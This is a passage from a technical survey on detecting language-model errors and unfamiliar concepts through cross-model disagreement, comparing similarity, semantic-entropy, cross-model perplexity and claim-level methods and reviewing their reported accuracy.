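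The models converged on one image rather than two. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, but whether they would converge in the same way is unknown. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected most submissions came from language models.

#### Setting a threshold

If a term is flagged as unfamiliar when the average similarity between models' descriptions falls below a threshold, that threshold has to be higher than the similarity expected when each model invents a different meaning. Five models could invent five different meanings for "entermolecule chemistry" and still average about 0.7. A threshold of 0.5, chosen because unrelated texts score about 0.1 and identical ones score 1, would not flag the term.

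The floor also depends on the prompt. Measured by the clustering method, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.90 across the 50 prompts and was above 0.8 for 11 of them, so no single threshold can suit them all.

Subtracting self-similarity, as Hamidieh and colleagues do, only partly corrects for the floor. Suppose for simplicity that pairs of answers with different meanings score the floor, f, and pairs with the same meaning score 1. The average similarity is then f + (1 − f) × the share of pairs that match in meaning. The subtraction cancels the first f but leaves the factor 1 − f, which still scales the difference.

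If two models disagree completely, with each always giving a different meaning, the epistemic score is 0.74 on a prompt with a floor of 0.26 but 0.10 on a prompt with a floor of 0.90. The second prompt would rank below a low-floor prompt on which the target always gives A and the other model gives A 80% of the time, which scores about 0.15. An experiment that compares familiar with unfamiliar concepts could therefore mistake a difference in floors for a difference in agreement.

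Even within one prompt, the cosine separates ideas only moderately well. When Schaeffer and colleagues used it to distinguish pairs that shared an idea from pairs that didn't, the median AUROC over the 15 labelled requests was 0.727. Averaging over many pairs reduces random errors, but it won't help if the embedding model systematically responds to wording more than to meaning.

A user can estimate the similarity floor for a given kind of prompt by writing several definitions of one term that differ in meaning but share the models' style, then comparing their embeddings. Comparing paraphrases of a single definition shows how high similarity gets when the meaning is the same. The threshold belongs between these two figures. The user needs to measure both again after changing the embedding model, because similarity scores depend on it. In Schaeffer and colleagues' metaphor experiment, the average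 similarity of one model's answers was 0.805 with one embedding model and 0.831 with another.

Their floor may slightly overestimate what the prompt alone contributes, because language models wrote all the answers and may share habits of style. Across unrelated prompts, answers from the same model were hardly more alike (0.111) than answers from different models (0.109), so style alone seems to add very little. Nobody can tell whether it adds more when the answers share a topic without comparing them to human answers.

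### Grouping answers by meaning

A yes-or-no judgement about whether two answers mean the same thing avoids the floor. Semantic entropy is built on such judgements. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it to detect what they call confabulations, which are arbitrary and incorrect answers. The calculation has four steps:

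1. Sample several answers from the model.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, so that anyone who accepted either one would have to accept both.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster c to get p(c). Long answers have tiny probabilities because they multiply many token probabilities together, so the method first adjusts for length.
4. Compute the entropy of the cluster probabilities p(c).

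In the running example, the target has a semantic entropy of 0.97 bits, and the second model, which always gives A, has 0 bits. A third model that always gave B would also have 0 bits, so averaging these entropies would not capture its disagreement with the second model.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, add a term for that conflict. They sort the answers of all the models into one shared set of clusters, which gives each model i a distribution pᵢ over the same meanings. They then define

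collaborative entropy = average semantic entropy + weighted average of D(pᵢ, p̄)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of one model's distribution from the weighted average p̄. With equal weights, this is the decomposition from the previous section applied to clusters of answers instead of single answers. For the target and the second model, the divergence term is 0.24 bits, whereas Hamidieh and colleagues' score was −0.08.

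Each D is asymmetric, as Sun and colleagues stress in contrasting it with alternatives such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. But the weighted average of D over all the models is the general form of that divergence, and it treats the models alike. With K equally weighted models, this average is at most log K, which it reaches when each model is certain of a meaning that no other model gives.

Sun and colleagues also interpret entropy and divergence jointly. They take high entropy with high divergence to mean "we do not know", and low entropy with high divergence to mean that the models are confident but disagree. These two readings seem fair, but the other two overlook the blind spots of the decomposition. Sun and colleagues describe low values of both as being "very sure", but models that all invent the same thing would also produce low values. They take high entropy with low divergence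 as a sign of several reasonable answers, but shared ignorance would produce the same pattern, and they acknowledge that ignorance can raise semantic entropy.

Mutual entailment is a strict test, which is its main weakness for descriptions. Suppose five models define a real term correctly and each adds a different detail. No definition entails any other, so each forms its own cluster. With equal weights on the five answers, the pooled entropy is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, the same as for five incompatible made-up definitions.

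Sun and colleagues tested their measure on question-answering datasets, where answers are typically short, so this matters less. They warn that even there, differences in verbosity or formatting could be mistaken for differences in meaning, and they suggest extracting the core answer before clustering.

### Scoring one model's text with another

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, need only one written answer. One model, the generator, writes it. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the answer and computes, for each token of the answer, the probability that it would have given to that token. If the answer has T tokens and the verifier gives token t the probability p(t), then

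cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × the sum of log p(t) over all T tokens)

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the verifier gives to the tokens in an answer. If an answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 10. This means that, on average, the tokens are as hard for the verifier to predict as a pick from ten equally likely tokens.

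Cross-model entropy, computed from the same reading, is the entropy of the verifier's distribution over its whole vocabulary, averaged over the positions in the answer. It measures how uncertain the verifier's next-token predictions are, regardless of which tokens the generator wrote.

Cross-model perplexity can be high when cross-model entropy is low. In Gorbett and Jana's illustration, a Llama model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and a Qwen model, acting as the verifier, gives that year a low probability. If the verifier puts most of its probability on 1941, perplexity is high at that position but entropy is low. If it spreads its probability over many years, both are high. Cross-model entropy is therefore closer to a measure of the verifier's own uncertainty than of disagreement, and that uncertainty might be more useful to know when the concept is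 unfamiliar.

Both scores depend only on the one answer that the generator wrote. In the running example, the generator writes its most likely answer, A. The verifier also gives A a high probability, so perplexity is close to 1. The 40% chance that the generator would have written B doesn't affect either score.

Gorbett and Jana note that perplexity can be high for a correct answer with unexpected wording, and that cross-model entropy is less sensitive to this. The problem is greater for long descriptions, which offer many more chances for unexpected wording than a date does.

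In a long description, a single crucial word also has little effect on perplexity. If the verifier gives every token in a 100-token description a probability of 0.5, perplexity is 2. If the probability of one crucial word drops to 0.001, perplexity rises only to 2.13. The verifier also computes each probability given the preceding text, so after a statement that entermolecule chemistry concerns the gut, a sentence about digestion may no longer receive a low probability.

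On mathematics problems, Gorbett and Jana found that scoring only the final answer kept most of the method's value for deciding when to call on a stronger model. Descriptions have no final answer to score, though a prompt could ask for a definition only a few words long.

### Comparing descriptions claim by claim

Models may agree about one part of a description and disagree about another. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) argues that a single score for the whole text is unsuitable because a long answer to a question such as "Who is George Orwell?" can mix correct claims with invented ones. The alternative is to break the text into claims and score each one.

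*Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (2024) describes several ways to compare two long answers. The crudest is to have GPT-3.5 rate their overall similarity. A finer method uses a claim detector to pick out the factual claims in one answer, then has GPT-3.5 check whether the other answer contains similar claims. Another compares only the named entities that appear in both, such as people and places.

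*DECK* (2026) proposes scoring a claim by the fraction of repeated answers that contain or support it. *SeSE* (2025) uses the same information to build a network that links each claim to every answer that entails it. It rates claims in densely connected regions as more certain than those at the edges.

These proposals compare repeated answers from one model. A cross-model version needs only a change in where the other answers come from:

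support for a claim = share of the other models' answers that entail it

disagreement about a description = 1 − average support for its claims

Suppose a target model writes that entermolecule chemistry is a branch of chemistry, that it studies molecules in the gut, and that it arose in the 1990s. Four other models also call it a branch of chemistry. One mentions the gut, three mention forces between molecules, and none gives a date. The target's three claims have support of 1, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.42, so disagreement is 1 − 0.42 = 0.58.

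The average hides differences between the claims. The first claim has full support because it can be guessed from the name of the field. Claim-level scores therefore also have a floor, and a description padded with safe generalities will seem well supported. The second claim contradicts three other models' descriptions, while the third is only missing from the other descriptions. Counting only entailment treats these two cases the same, although contradiction is much stronger evidence that one of the descriptions is wrong. For a question about what a term means, it would make sense to discard claims that follow from the term itself and look mainly at the claim that defines it.

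Matching claims between answers is also difficult. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) points out that one answer may split a claim that another states whole, or merge two claims into one, so the claims need not correspond one to one. It adds that the probability a model gives to a passage depends on length and phrasing, which makes the entropy formulas hard to apply to long texts. *DECK* likewise leaves matching claims across reworded answers as an open problem.

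*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) compares responses from different models in detail and uses the comparison to repair them. One of its prompts contains a response and a set of other texts, with instructions to find recurring differences and write an improved version. This could remove a mistake that only one model makes. But if most of the texts contain the same fabricated claim, the model may add it to the response.

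### Access and cost

The methods differ considerably in what they require. The table assumes five models and, for the comparison of claims, a four-sentence description. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found about five claims per sentence, so such a description would contain about 20 claims.

| Method | Access needed | Text the models write | Further work |
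|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity (Hamidieh and colleagues) | Text only | Two answers from each model | Ten embeddings |
| Shared meaning clusters (Sun and colleagues) | Text and the probability of each answer, or answer counts as a substitute | Several answers from each model; two each in this example | Up to 90 entailment checks for ten answers |
| Cross-model perplexity and entropy (Gorbett and Jana) | Text from the generator, token probabilities from the verifier | One answer from the generator | One reading by each verifier |
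| Support for claims | Text only | One answer from each model and a list of the target's claims | About 80 entailment checks |

Hamidieh and colleagues use ten answers, no more than many single-model methods use, and comparing embeddings takes almost no compute. Measuring support for claims takes more compute if the user also extracts the claims in the other answers. In the tests in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, which used repeated answers from one model, extracting these claims roughly tripled the number of distinct claims. At that rate the 80 checks would become about 240, and different models might well produce more distinct claims than one model answering repeatedly.

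Reading takes a model much less computation than writing, because it can process all the tokens of an existing text at once but must generate new ones one at a time. Gorbett and Jana estimate that, compared with having the verifier read an answer of T tokens, having it write its own answer takes between 1 and T times as much computation, and semantic entropy with ten samples takes between 10 and 10 × T times as much. Their method requires the least computation of the four, but a user with access only to commercial services that return no token probabilities needs at least one open model to act as the verifier.

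## Does disagreement predict wrong answers?

On questions with known answers, disagreement between models usually predicts errors better than variation among one model's repeated answers. How much better depends heavily on the kind of question and the models compared.

A short calculation shows what the result depends on. Suppose each question has one right answer, and a system raises a warning whenever a second model's answer differs from the first model's. Let s be the share of the first model's wrong answers that the second model repeats, and let e be the share of the first model's right answers that the second model contradicts. A wrong answer triggers the warning with probability 1 − s and a right one with probability e. Counting ties as half, this gives

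AUROC = 1 − (s + e)/2

If the second model is always right, s and e are both 0 and the AUROC is 1. If it always gives the first model's answer, s is 1, e is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5. A weak second model can still be useful. For example, the AUROC is 0.75 if the second model disagrees with half of the first model's right answers but never repeats its wrong ones.

### Five models on ten tasks

Hamidieh and colleagues ran the broadest test. They used five models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters each: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen2.5. They gave the models 100 prompts from each of ten tasks. Seven tasks were question answering, and the others were school mathematics, German–English translation and news summaries. To keep the number of answers equal, they compared ten answers from one model with two from each of the five.

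A larger model, Llama 3 70B, graded the answers against reference answers. When the researchers checked 100 of its grades by hand, they disagreed with fewer than 6%.

The table gives the AUROC for nine of the tasks, averaged over the five models. The last column is for the total score, which includes the within-model variation that the epistemic score subtracts.

| Task | Within-model variation | Epistemic score | Total score |
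|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| NQ-open (real search queries) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
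| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The total score beat within-model variation on every task, by 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on CoQA. On translation, which the table leaves out, the gain was 0.13, from 0.74 to 0.87, when averaged from the paper's results for individual models. The paper's summary table instead puts both translation scores below 0.4. Of the 50 combinations of model and task, 42 improved and eight got worse, five of them with Llama. Llama was the most accurate of the five models on mathematics, and its AUROC there fell from 0.73 to 0.63, possibly because weaker models contradicted its right answers.

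The CoQA gain is much less certain than the HotpotQA gain because it rests on far fewer errors. Each model answered 93% to 97% of the 100 CoQA questions correctly, so together they made only 23 errors, compared with 183 on HotpotQA. The models also made few errors on translation, so that result is uncertain too.

The epistemic score alone did worse than within-model variation on six of the nine tasks in the table. The difference was large on TriviaQA, where the epistemic score reached 0.60 and within-model variation reached 0.77. A model that gives several different answers to a trivia question is probably guessing, and the subtraction removes that evidence.

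The epistemic score was most useful for answers that a model repeats consistently. Hamidieh and colleagues pooled all the tasks and sorted the answers by within-model variation. In the lowest third, wrong answers had higher epistemic scores than right ones, and the difference shrank as within-model variation rose. Among the most self-consistent 5% of answers, wrong ones still had significantly higher epistemic scores. These answers have so little within-model variation to subtract that their epistemic score is almost the same as the total.

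Asking one model more times helped less than comparing answers from different models. On TriviaQA, going from 5 to 20 answers per model raised the average AUROC only from 0.74 to 0.77, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.89. The exact size of the advantage is unclear, because the paper's main results give 0.82 rather than 0.89, despite using twice as many answers.

They also tested two commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The total score raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o (2024). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), the AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58, still close to chance.

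The effect on a system that declines to answer uncertain questions was modest. On HotpotQA, the five models were right 63% of the time on average. Declining the most uncertain fifth of the questions raised accuracy on the rest to 66% with within-model variation and to 69% with the total score. It would have risen to 79% if the models had been wrong on every declined question. On TruthfulQA, accuracy was slightly lower with the total score (73%) than with within-model variation (75%).

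### One right answer or many

Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement is most informative when models know the same things. To measure this overlap, they took each pair of models and divided the number of questions both answered correctly by the number at least one answered correctly. They called the average over all pairs redundancy. If two models each get 60 questions right and have 40 of these in common, their redundancy is 40/80, or 0.5.

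Across tasks, the AUROC of the epistemic score rose with redundancy (r = +0.72, p = 0.03). It fell just as strongly with the accuracy gain from always picking a model that had the right answer (r = −0.72). When models get different questions right, they often contradict each other's right answers, so e is high even when an answer is right. Disagreement predicts wrong answers best when the models get the same questions right and give different answers to the rest.

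A second cause of false alarms is that a task may have many valid answers. Two good summaries of a news article can emphasise different points, so two models can disagree when both are right. XSum, a news summarisation dataset, has this problem, and the models also had low accuracy on it and succeeded on different articles. The epistemic score performed worst on this dataset in the analysis.

The correlation is based on about ten tasks, and redundancy is closely tied to accuracy. Two models that are each right 95% of the time must have a redundancy of at least 0.9. The result may therefore partly mean that the score does better on easy tasks, the easiest of which have very few errors to detect. The explanation about scattered wrong answers is plausible, but this correlation only weakly supports it.

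Definitions probably fall between trivia and summaries, because an established term has one correct meaning but many correct explanations.

### When one model reads another's answer

Gorbett and Jana's less compute-intensive method uses cross-model perplexity or entropy. They tested it on seven open models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters to Llama 3 with 8 billion. In every pair, the verifier was at least as accurate as the generator.

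The method did best on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter. Over 15 pairs, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the generator's own predictions and 0.61 for the generator's own perplexity. It was the best of the four scores in 12 of the 15 pairs.

Cross-model measures did less well on TriviaQA. When Qwen2.5 7B verified Llama 3 8B's answers to questions that came with a supporting passage, the generator's own perplexity had an AUROC of 0.885, against 0.772 for cross-model perplexity and 0.875 for cross-model entropy. The generator's own perplexity also had the higher AUROC when Qwen verified the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, both with the passage (0.810 against 0.688 for cross-model perplexity) and without it (0.851 against 0.738). The worst case was Qwen verifying Mistral 7B, where cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, which is below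 chance, while the generator's own entropy had 0.85.

More expensive methods often did better. The table gives mean AUROC over the pairs whose accuracies differed by more than five percentage points.

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
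| Verifier writes its own answer, and the two are compared | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers from the generator | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

When the verifier answered the question itself, checking whether the two answers matched worked better than both lower-compute scores on all four tests. The difference was small on MMLU but very large in mathematics, where two solutions can use different words and still reach the same number. This comparison seems like the better choice when there is enough compute to generate a second answer.

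### Is the second model just better?

If the second model is much stronger than the first, disagreement may indicate little more than that the second model knows the answer. The mathematics results suggest that this accounts for much of the signal, since AUROC rose with the second model's accuracy on GSM8K. With Qwen2.5 7B as the second model, which solved 90% of the problems, AUROC averaged 0.96 over six generators. With Llama 3 8B, which solved 61%, it averaged 0.86 over four generators. With Qwen2.5 0.5B, which solved 24%, it was 0.74 in a single pair.

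Gorbett and Jana argue that different training matters more than superior ability on some tasks. On MMLU, they found almost no correlation between the AUROC of cross-model perplexity and the gap in accuracy between the two models (+0.12, p = 0.71). Their best MMLU result, an AUROC of 0.90, came from two models of the same size, with Qwen2.5 7B verifying OLMo 3 7B. On TriviaQA, larger gaps were associated with better detection of wrong answers (+0.63, p = 0.03), presumably because a verifier needs to know facts that the generator doesn't. On GSM8K, the correlation was not significant (−0.22).

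But models of the same size can differ in ability, and Qwen was 15 percentage points more accurate than OLMo on that test. The MMLU and TriviaQA results include five pairs of models with accuracies within five points, and in all five the generator's own entropy predicted wrong answers better than cross-model perplexity did. The reported p-values suggest that the correlations leave these pairs out. So the evidence that different training is enough, without greater ability, is weaker than the correlations suggest.

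Gorbett and Jana did not test verifiers that were weaker than the generator. Hamidieh and colleagues did so on TriviaQA, keeping the other models at 7 to 9 billion parameters while increasing the size of the tested model, up to Qwen2.5 32B. The total score and within-model variation both got worse as the tested model grew, but the total score remained better. Xue and colleagues also found gains from weaker verifiers. A stronger model correcting a weaker one can't explain these results.

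The second model needs to differ substantially from the tested model. When Hamidieh and colleagues replaced the other companies' models with copies of the tested model with slightly altered weights, the gains were smaller and less consistent. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reports a similar result for copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model stored at different numerical precisions. The entropy of the model's own answer had an AUROC of 0.682, and disagreement between the copies added only a little, less than asking again with the answer options in a different order. For near-copies like these, s is close to 1.

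The choice of partner matters even among separately built models. In the study by Ali, the two larger models used to detect Qwen2.5 7B's errors were Mistral Small 22B and Gemma 2 9B, which gave an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.653 for 100 of Qwen's own answers. But the average AUROC over all 253 possible pairs of partners was only 0.671, and just 16% of the pairs did significantly better than Qwen's own answers. The same rule for choosing partners (the largest models from other families) helped with Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and SmolLM2 1.7B, but not with Phi-3-mini.

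The second model's ability and independence both seem to matter, and a user who can choose should probably look first for an accurate one. If the user already has the best available model, any second model will be weaker, so the most relevant evidence comes from tests that used weaker second models. Those tests cover few models and mostly trivia-style questions.

### When to ask for a second opinion

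Xue and colleagues tested 20 pairings of target and verifier, drawn from five models, on three sets of factual questions. The models, all from 2023 and 2024, were Llama 3 70B, Mixtral, Merlinite and two sizes of Llama 2. With Llama 3 70B as the verifier, cross-model comparison raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 on average, depending on the dataset.

The rule accepts very consistent answers and rejects very inconsistent ones without consulting the verifier. It can skip the verifier on only a fairly small share of questions if it is to keep most of the gain. Keeping 95% of the gain meant consulting the verifier on 72% to 87% of the questions, and keeping 70% still meant consulting it on 40% to 49%.

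An example in the paper's appendix shows the danger of accepting a model's consistent answers without comparing them with another model's. When asked who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)", Llama 3 70B named Elkie Brooks nine times out of ten and Chris Rea, the right answer, once. Mixtral, the weaker model, named Chris Rea all ten times. Llama's within-model variation was 0.18, while the dissimilarity between the two models was 0.92. A rule that accepted every answer with within-model variation below 0.2 would have accepted Elkie Brooks.

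With a weak verifier, detection improved at first as they consulted it on more questions, then got worse. Their rule ignores the target's self-consistency once it has called the verifier, so calling a weak verifier on every question replaces useful evidence with a poor second opinion. A weighted average of the self-consistency and verifier-based scores came close to the best performance they thought achievable. The decline is therefore a reason to combine the scores, and it doesn't show that confident answers need no checking.

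The skipped checks matter more when confident answers are often wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* measured how often this happens on GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. In a smaller test of 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was this consistent on 88% of them and wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-tier model, was wrong on 20% of the questions it answered consistently.

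On questions this hard, accepting consistent answers unchecked would let through many errors, which favours the position of Hamidieh and colleagues. On easy questions, most checks of consistent answers would find no errors, so the rule of Xue and colleagues is a reasonable way to save money.

### Older models, newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are from 2023 to 2025, and many are small. The Claude models in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* are the most recent, but that study tested self-consistency and shared mistakes, not how well disagreement between models separates right answers from wrong ones. None of these studies measured this for the best models of late 2026.

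*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a testbed that runs many models on the same software tasks. When the developers tried a second model to cut costs, it disagreed with the first about one piece of code. The disagreement revealed a faulty translation that the system had already accepted. The developers treat disagreement as a good reason to look more closely and agreement as weak evidence that the code is right. One incident can't show how often disagreement is a false alarm.

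Newer models could make the signal stronger or weaker. More accurate models contradict each other's right answers less often, which lowers e and strengthens the signal. But the errors that remain may be the ones that nearly every model makes, which would raise s and weaken it. Figures from small models of 2024 are therefore a poor guide to the size of the signal today.

### From errors to unfamiliar inputs

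In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) used several models to decide when one of them should decline to answer. In their "Cooperate" method, other models comment on an answer, and a judge model decides whether to accept it. In "Compete", other models argue for different answers, and the system declines if the first model changes its answer in most attempts. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 2 70B and ChatGPT on four tasks. In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and task, one of these methods gave the highest accuracy on the questions the system answered.

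Part of this success came from declining more questions. When ChatGPT used Compete on MMLU, 94.7% of its answers were right, but judging by the published figures, it answered only about a third of the questions. With a simple threshold on self-consistency, it answered about 80% of them, and 76.6% of those answers were right. The decision whether to answer was also correct more often with the threshold (74% of the time, against 60% with Compete).

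Feng and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model might need to decline to answer: its training data lack the knowledge, it has not absorbed the knowledge, or its answer would be wrong. They based their evaluation on the third because users see the answers but not the training data. The other experiments in this section also test whether answers are wrong, mostly with questions about established facts.

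Feng and colleagues tested one kind of unfamiliar input, questions about 2023 elections that took place after the models' training data ended. Compete declined these most often. But it also declined two thirds of ordinary questions in some settings, so it may have declined many election questions for reasons other than their novelty. Showing that it detects novelty would require comparing its refusal rates on new and familiar questions of the same kind.

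The same applies to disagreement. If models disagree on a share u of unfamiliar inputs and a share f of familiar ones, a warning based on disagreement detects unfamiliar inputs with

AUROC = (1 + u − f)/2

Experiments on errors don't directly measure how often models disagree on familiar or unfamiliar inputs. In a hypothetical case, two models disagree on 80% of the familiar questions that the first one gets wrong and on 20% of those it gets right, so the AUROC for errors is 0.80. If the first model gets 40% of familiar questions wrong, the two models disagree on 44% of familiar questions. If they also invent the same meaning for half of the unfamiliar terms and disagree on the other half, the AUROC for unfamiliar terms is only 0.53. This is barely above chance, so disagreement would be almost useless for finding unfamiliar terms even though it is good at finding errors.

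## Do models diverge more on concepts they have never met?

A search in late 2026 found no study that tested this directly. A direct test would have several models describe the same concepts in their own words, ranging from famous concepts to nonexistent ones, and compare the descriptions at each level of familiarity. The indirect evidence is mixed. Models choose the same answers about made-up concepts far more often than chance would predict, but most of the software names they invent are unique to one model.

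### The closest experiment

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. Li and Shi asked 36 models the same open question about each of 4,685 people, tools, companies and other named things. They gave each model the name and a short description, such as a job and a field, and asked it to write what it knew in about 150 words or answer "unknown". Some names were famous and others obscure, and Li and Shi added a few dozen fictional ones. A judge model then used a reference text to decide whether each answer contained at least one specific, true fact that the prompt hadn't revealed.

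If a share p of the 36 models passes this test for a name, two different models picked at random get opposite verdicts with probability 2 × p × (1 − p) × 36/35. Because p varies between names in a group, putting the group's average p into the formula gives an upper limit on the group's average rate of disagreement.

| Group | Average share of models that passed | Chance that two models get opposite verdicts, at most |
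|---|---|---|
| Fictional people and tools | 1% | 2% |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 12% | 22% |
| Working researchers | 40% | 49% |
| Computer science faculty | 55% | 51% |
| Open-source projects | 87% | 23% |
| Well-known machine learning methods | 92% | 15% |

Models' verdicts can differ often only when some models know a name and others don't. This fits Li and Shi's observation that models disagreed most about competition medallists and little-known academics, and hardly at all about famous methods, conferences and books. Verdicts on fictional names nearly always match, because no model can state a true fact about a person who doesn't exist. A system that measured only disagreement would therefore score an invented professor about the same as a Nobel laureate.

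These verdicts come from comparing each answer with a reference, not with other models' answers. A failing answer may be the word "unknown" or a confident false biography, and two false biographies may or may not match. Of about 128,000 answers that weren't refusals, roughly 44,000 contained no verified fact. Li and Shi released all the responses, so anyone could compare those 44,000 with each other.

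Their embedding scores give a rough hint of the result. Passing answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with the reference text, and failing answers, excluding refusals, averaged 0.80. If two answers share only what each has in common with the reference, their similarity to each other is about the product of their scores, or 0.77 for two passing answers and 0.64 for two failing ones. So failing answers may well differ more from each other, as the hypothesis predicts. But this estimate assumes that models don't invent the same things, which is the point in dispute, and the scores of passing and failing answers overlapped heavily.

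Li and Shi also tested 258 news events from 2021 to 2023, sorted by how many views each event's Wikipedia article had in its first year. For the least-viewed tenth, 61% of answers contained a verified fact, 12% were refusals, and the other 27% described the event without one verified detail. For the most-viewed tenth, only 4% of answers described the event without a verified detail. Models therefore have much more room to give different accounts of less familiar events, though these figures don't measure whether their accounts actually differ.

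In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), several models wrote long descriptions of entities graded by popularity. In English, every model was most accurate on the popular entities and least accurate on the rare ones. GPT-5's factuality scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 for popular entities and from 0.50 to 0.63 for rare ones. Lower accuracy makes disagreement possible, but two models can also make the same false statement, so these scores alone don't establish that models disagree more about rare entities.

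*LLMpedia* (2026) had three models each write an encyclopedia, starting from the same subject and following the links in its own articles. Only 7.3% of subjects appeared in all three encyclopedias. Wikipedia covered 94% of these shared subjects but only 71% to 72% of the others, which suggests that the models overlapped mostly on well-known subjects and diverged on obscure ones. *LLMpedia* attributes this to real differences in knowledge. However, the models chose their own subjects, and an early difference in links leads to very different articles later, so the low overlap doesn't show that the models would describe the same obscure subject differently.

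### Agreement about made-up concepts

The best-known evidence against the hypothesis comes from *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). In this study, one model wrote a multiple-choice question about a concept it had just made up, as if the concept were real, and marked one of the four options as correct. A second model was given only the question and the options, in shuffled order, and chose one. One question was which celestial event heralds the return of the Enlightened Sage Paulasha in the Zorban faith, and the options included the Eclipse of the Twin Moons and the Rising of the Blue Comet. The Zorban faith does not exist, so prior knowledge cannot supply the answer, and random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

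The experiment used 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families. For each of 17 college subjects, each model wrote 20 questions directly and 20 more by first composing a textbook-style paragraph about an invented concept and then asking about the paragraph. Every model answered all 8,840 questions, including its own, without seeing the paragraphs.

On direct questions, models picked the intended option 54% of the time on average. They usually did best on questions that they or a model of the same family had written. On questions that came from a paragraph, the average rose to 86%, and some pairs reached 96%.

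These rates leave out refusals. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B often declined the direct questions, whichever model had written them. Refusals almost disappeared on the paragraph questions, where the models also agreed most. The exception was Claude 3 Opus, but even it answered 87% of the paragraph questions, compared with 44% of the direct ones.

Zhou and colleagues looked for simple explanations. Three AI researchers guessed the answers to 340 of the questions and did much worse than every model, especially on the paragraph questions. The sample is small and unusual, but the results suggest that the clues weren't obvious to people. One clue was length, since for most question writers the correct option was the longest in more than half of the paragraph questions. This tendency was slight in the direct questions. A model that always chose the longest option would therefore easily beat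 chance on the paragraph questions but score well below 86%.

The amount of text also seems to matter. When a model wrote five questions in a row, other models answered the later ones more accurately, and they did better on long questions than on short ones. A question based on a paragraph may contain more hints about the imagined concept. Zhou and colleagues note that these are correlations, so length itself may not be the cause.

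The effect also appeared outside academic subjects. When the models wrote questions about imaginary short stories, such as what message Sarah found in an antique locket (the intended answer was a secret code), the success rate was again 54%. It rose only to 58% when the model writing the questions had written the story first.

This could make disagreement worse than chance as a warning sign. If two models answer the same unfamiliar questions and each misses the intended option on only 14% of them, they disagree on at most 28%. Suppose the same models disagreed on 44% of familiar questions, as in the hypothetical case at the end of the previous section. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar questions would then be at most (1 + 0.28 − 0.44)/2 = 0.42, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Zhou and colleagues had no matching questions about real concepts, so the actual figure is unknown.

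All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, and a search found no replication on newer ones.

### Choosing an option and writing a description

Picking from a list is much easier for a model than describing a concept from scratch. The list rules out nearly everything the model might otherwise have written, so a weak preference among the options is enough to produce agreement.

How often two models agree depends on the question format and the temperature, even when they assign the same probabilities to each meaning of an invented term. Suppose both give one meaning a probability of 0.02 and each of 98 others a probability of 0.01. If they write freely at temperature 1, they give the same meaning only about 1% of the time. If the question instead lists the more likely meaning and three of the others, they match 28% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0, which the answering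 models used in the experiment.

A check by Zhou and colleagues suggests that much of the agreement came from showing the models a list of options. They hid the options from four open models and computed how probable each option was as a free reply to the question. The most probable option was the intended one about a third of the time for direct questions and about half the time for paragraph questions. Both rates are above the 25% expected by chance, so the models do share some preferences without seeing the options side by side. But both are much lower than the 54% and 86% reached when the models saw the options. Truly free answers would probably match even less often, since this check considered only four candidate texts.

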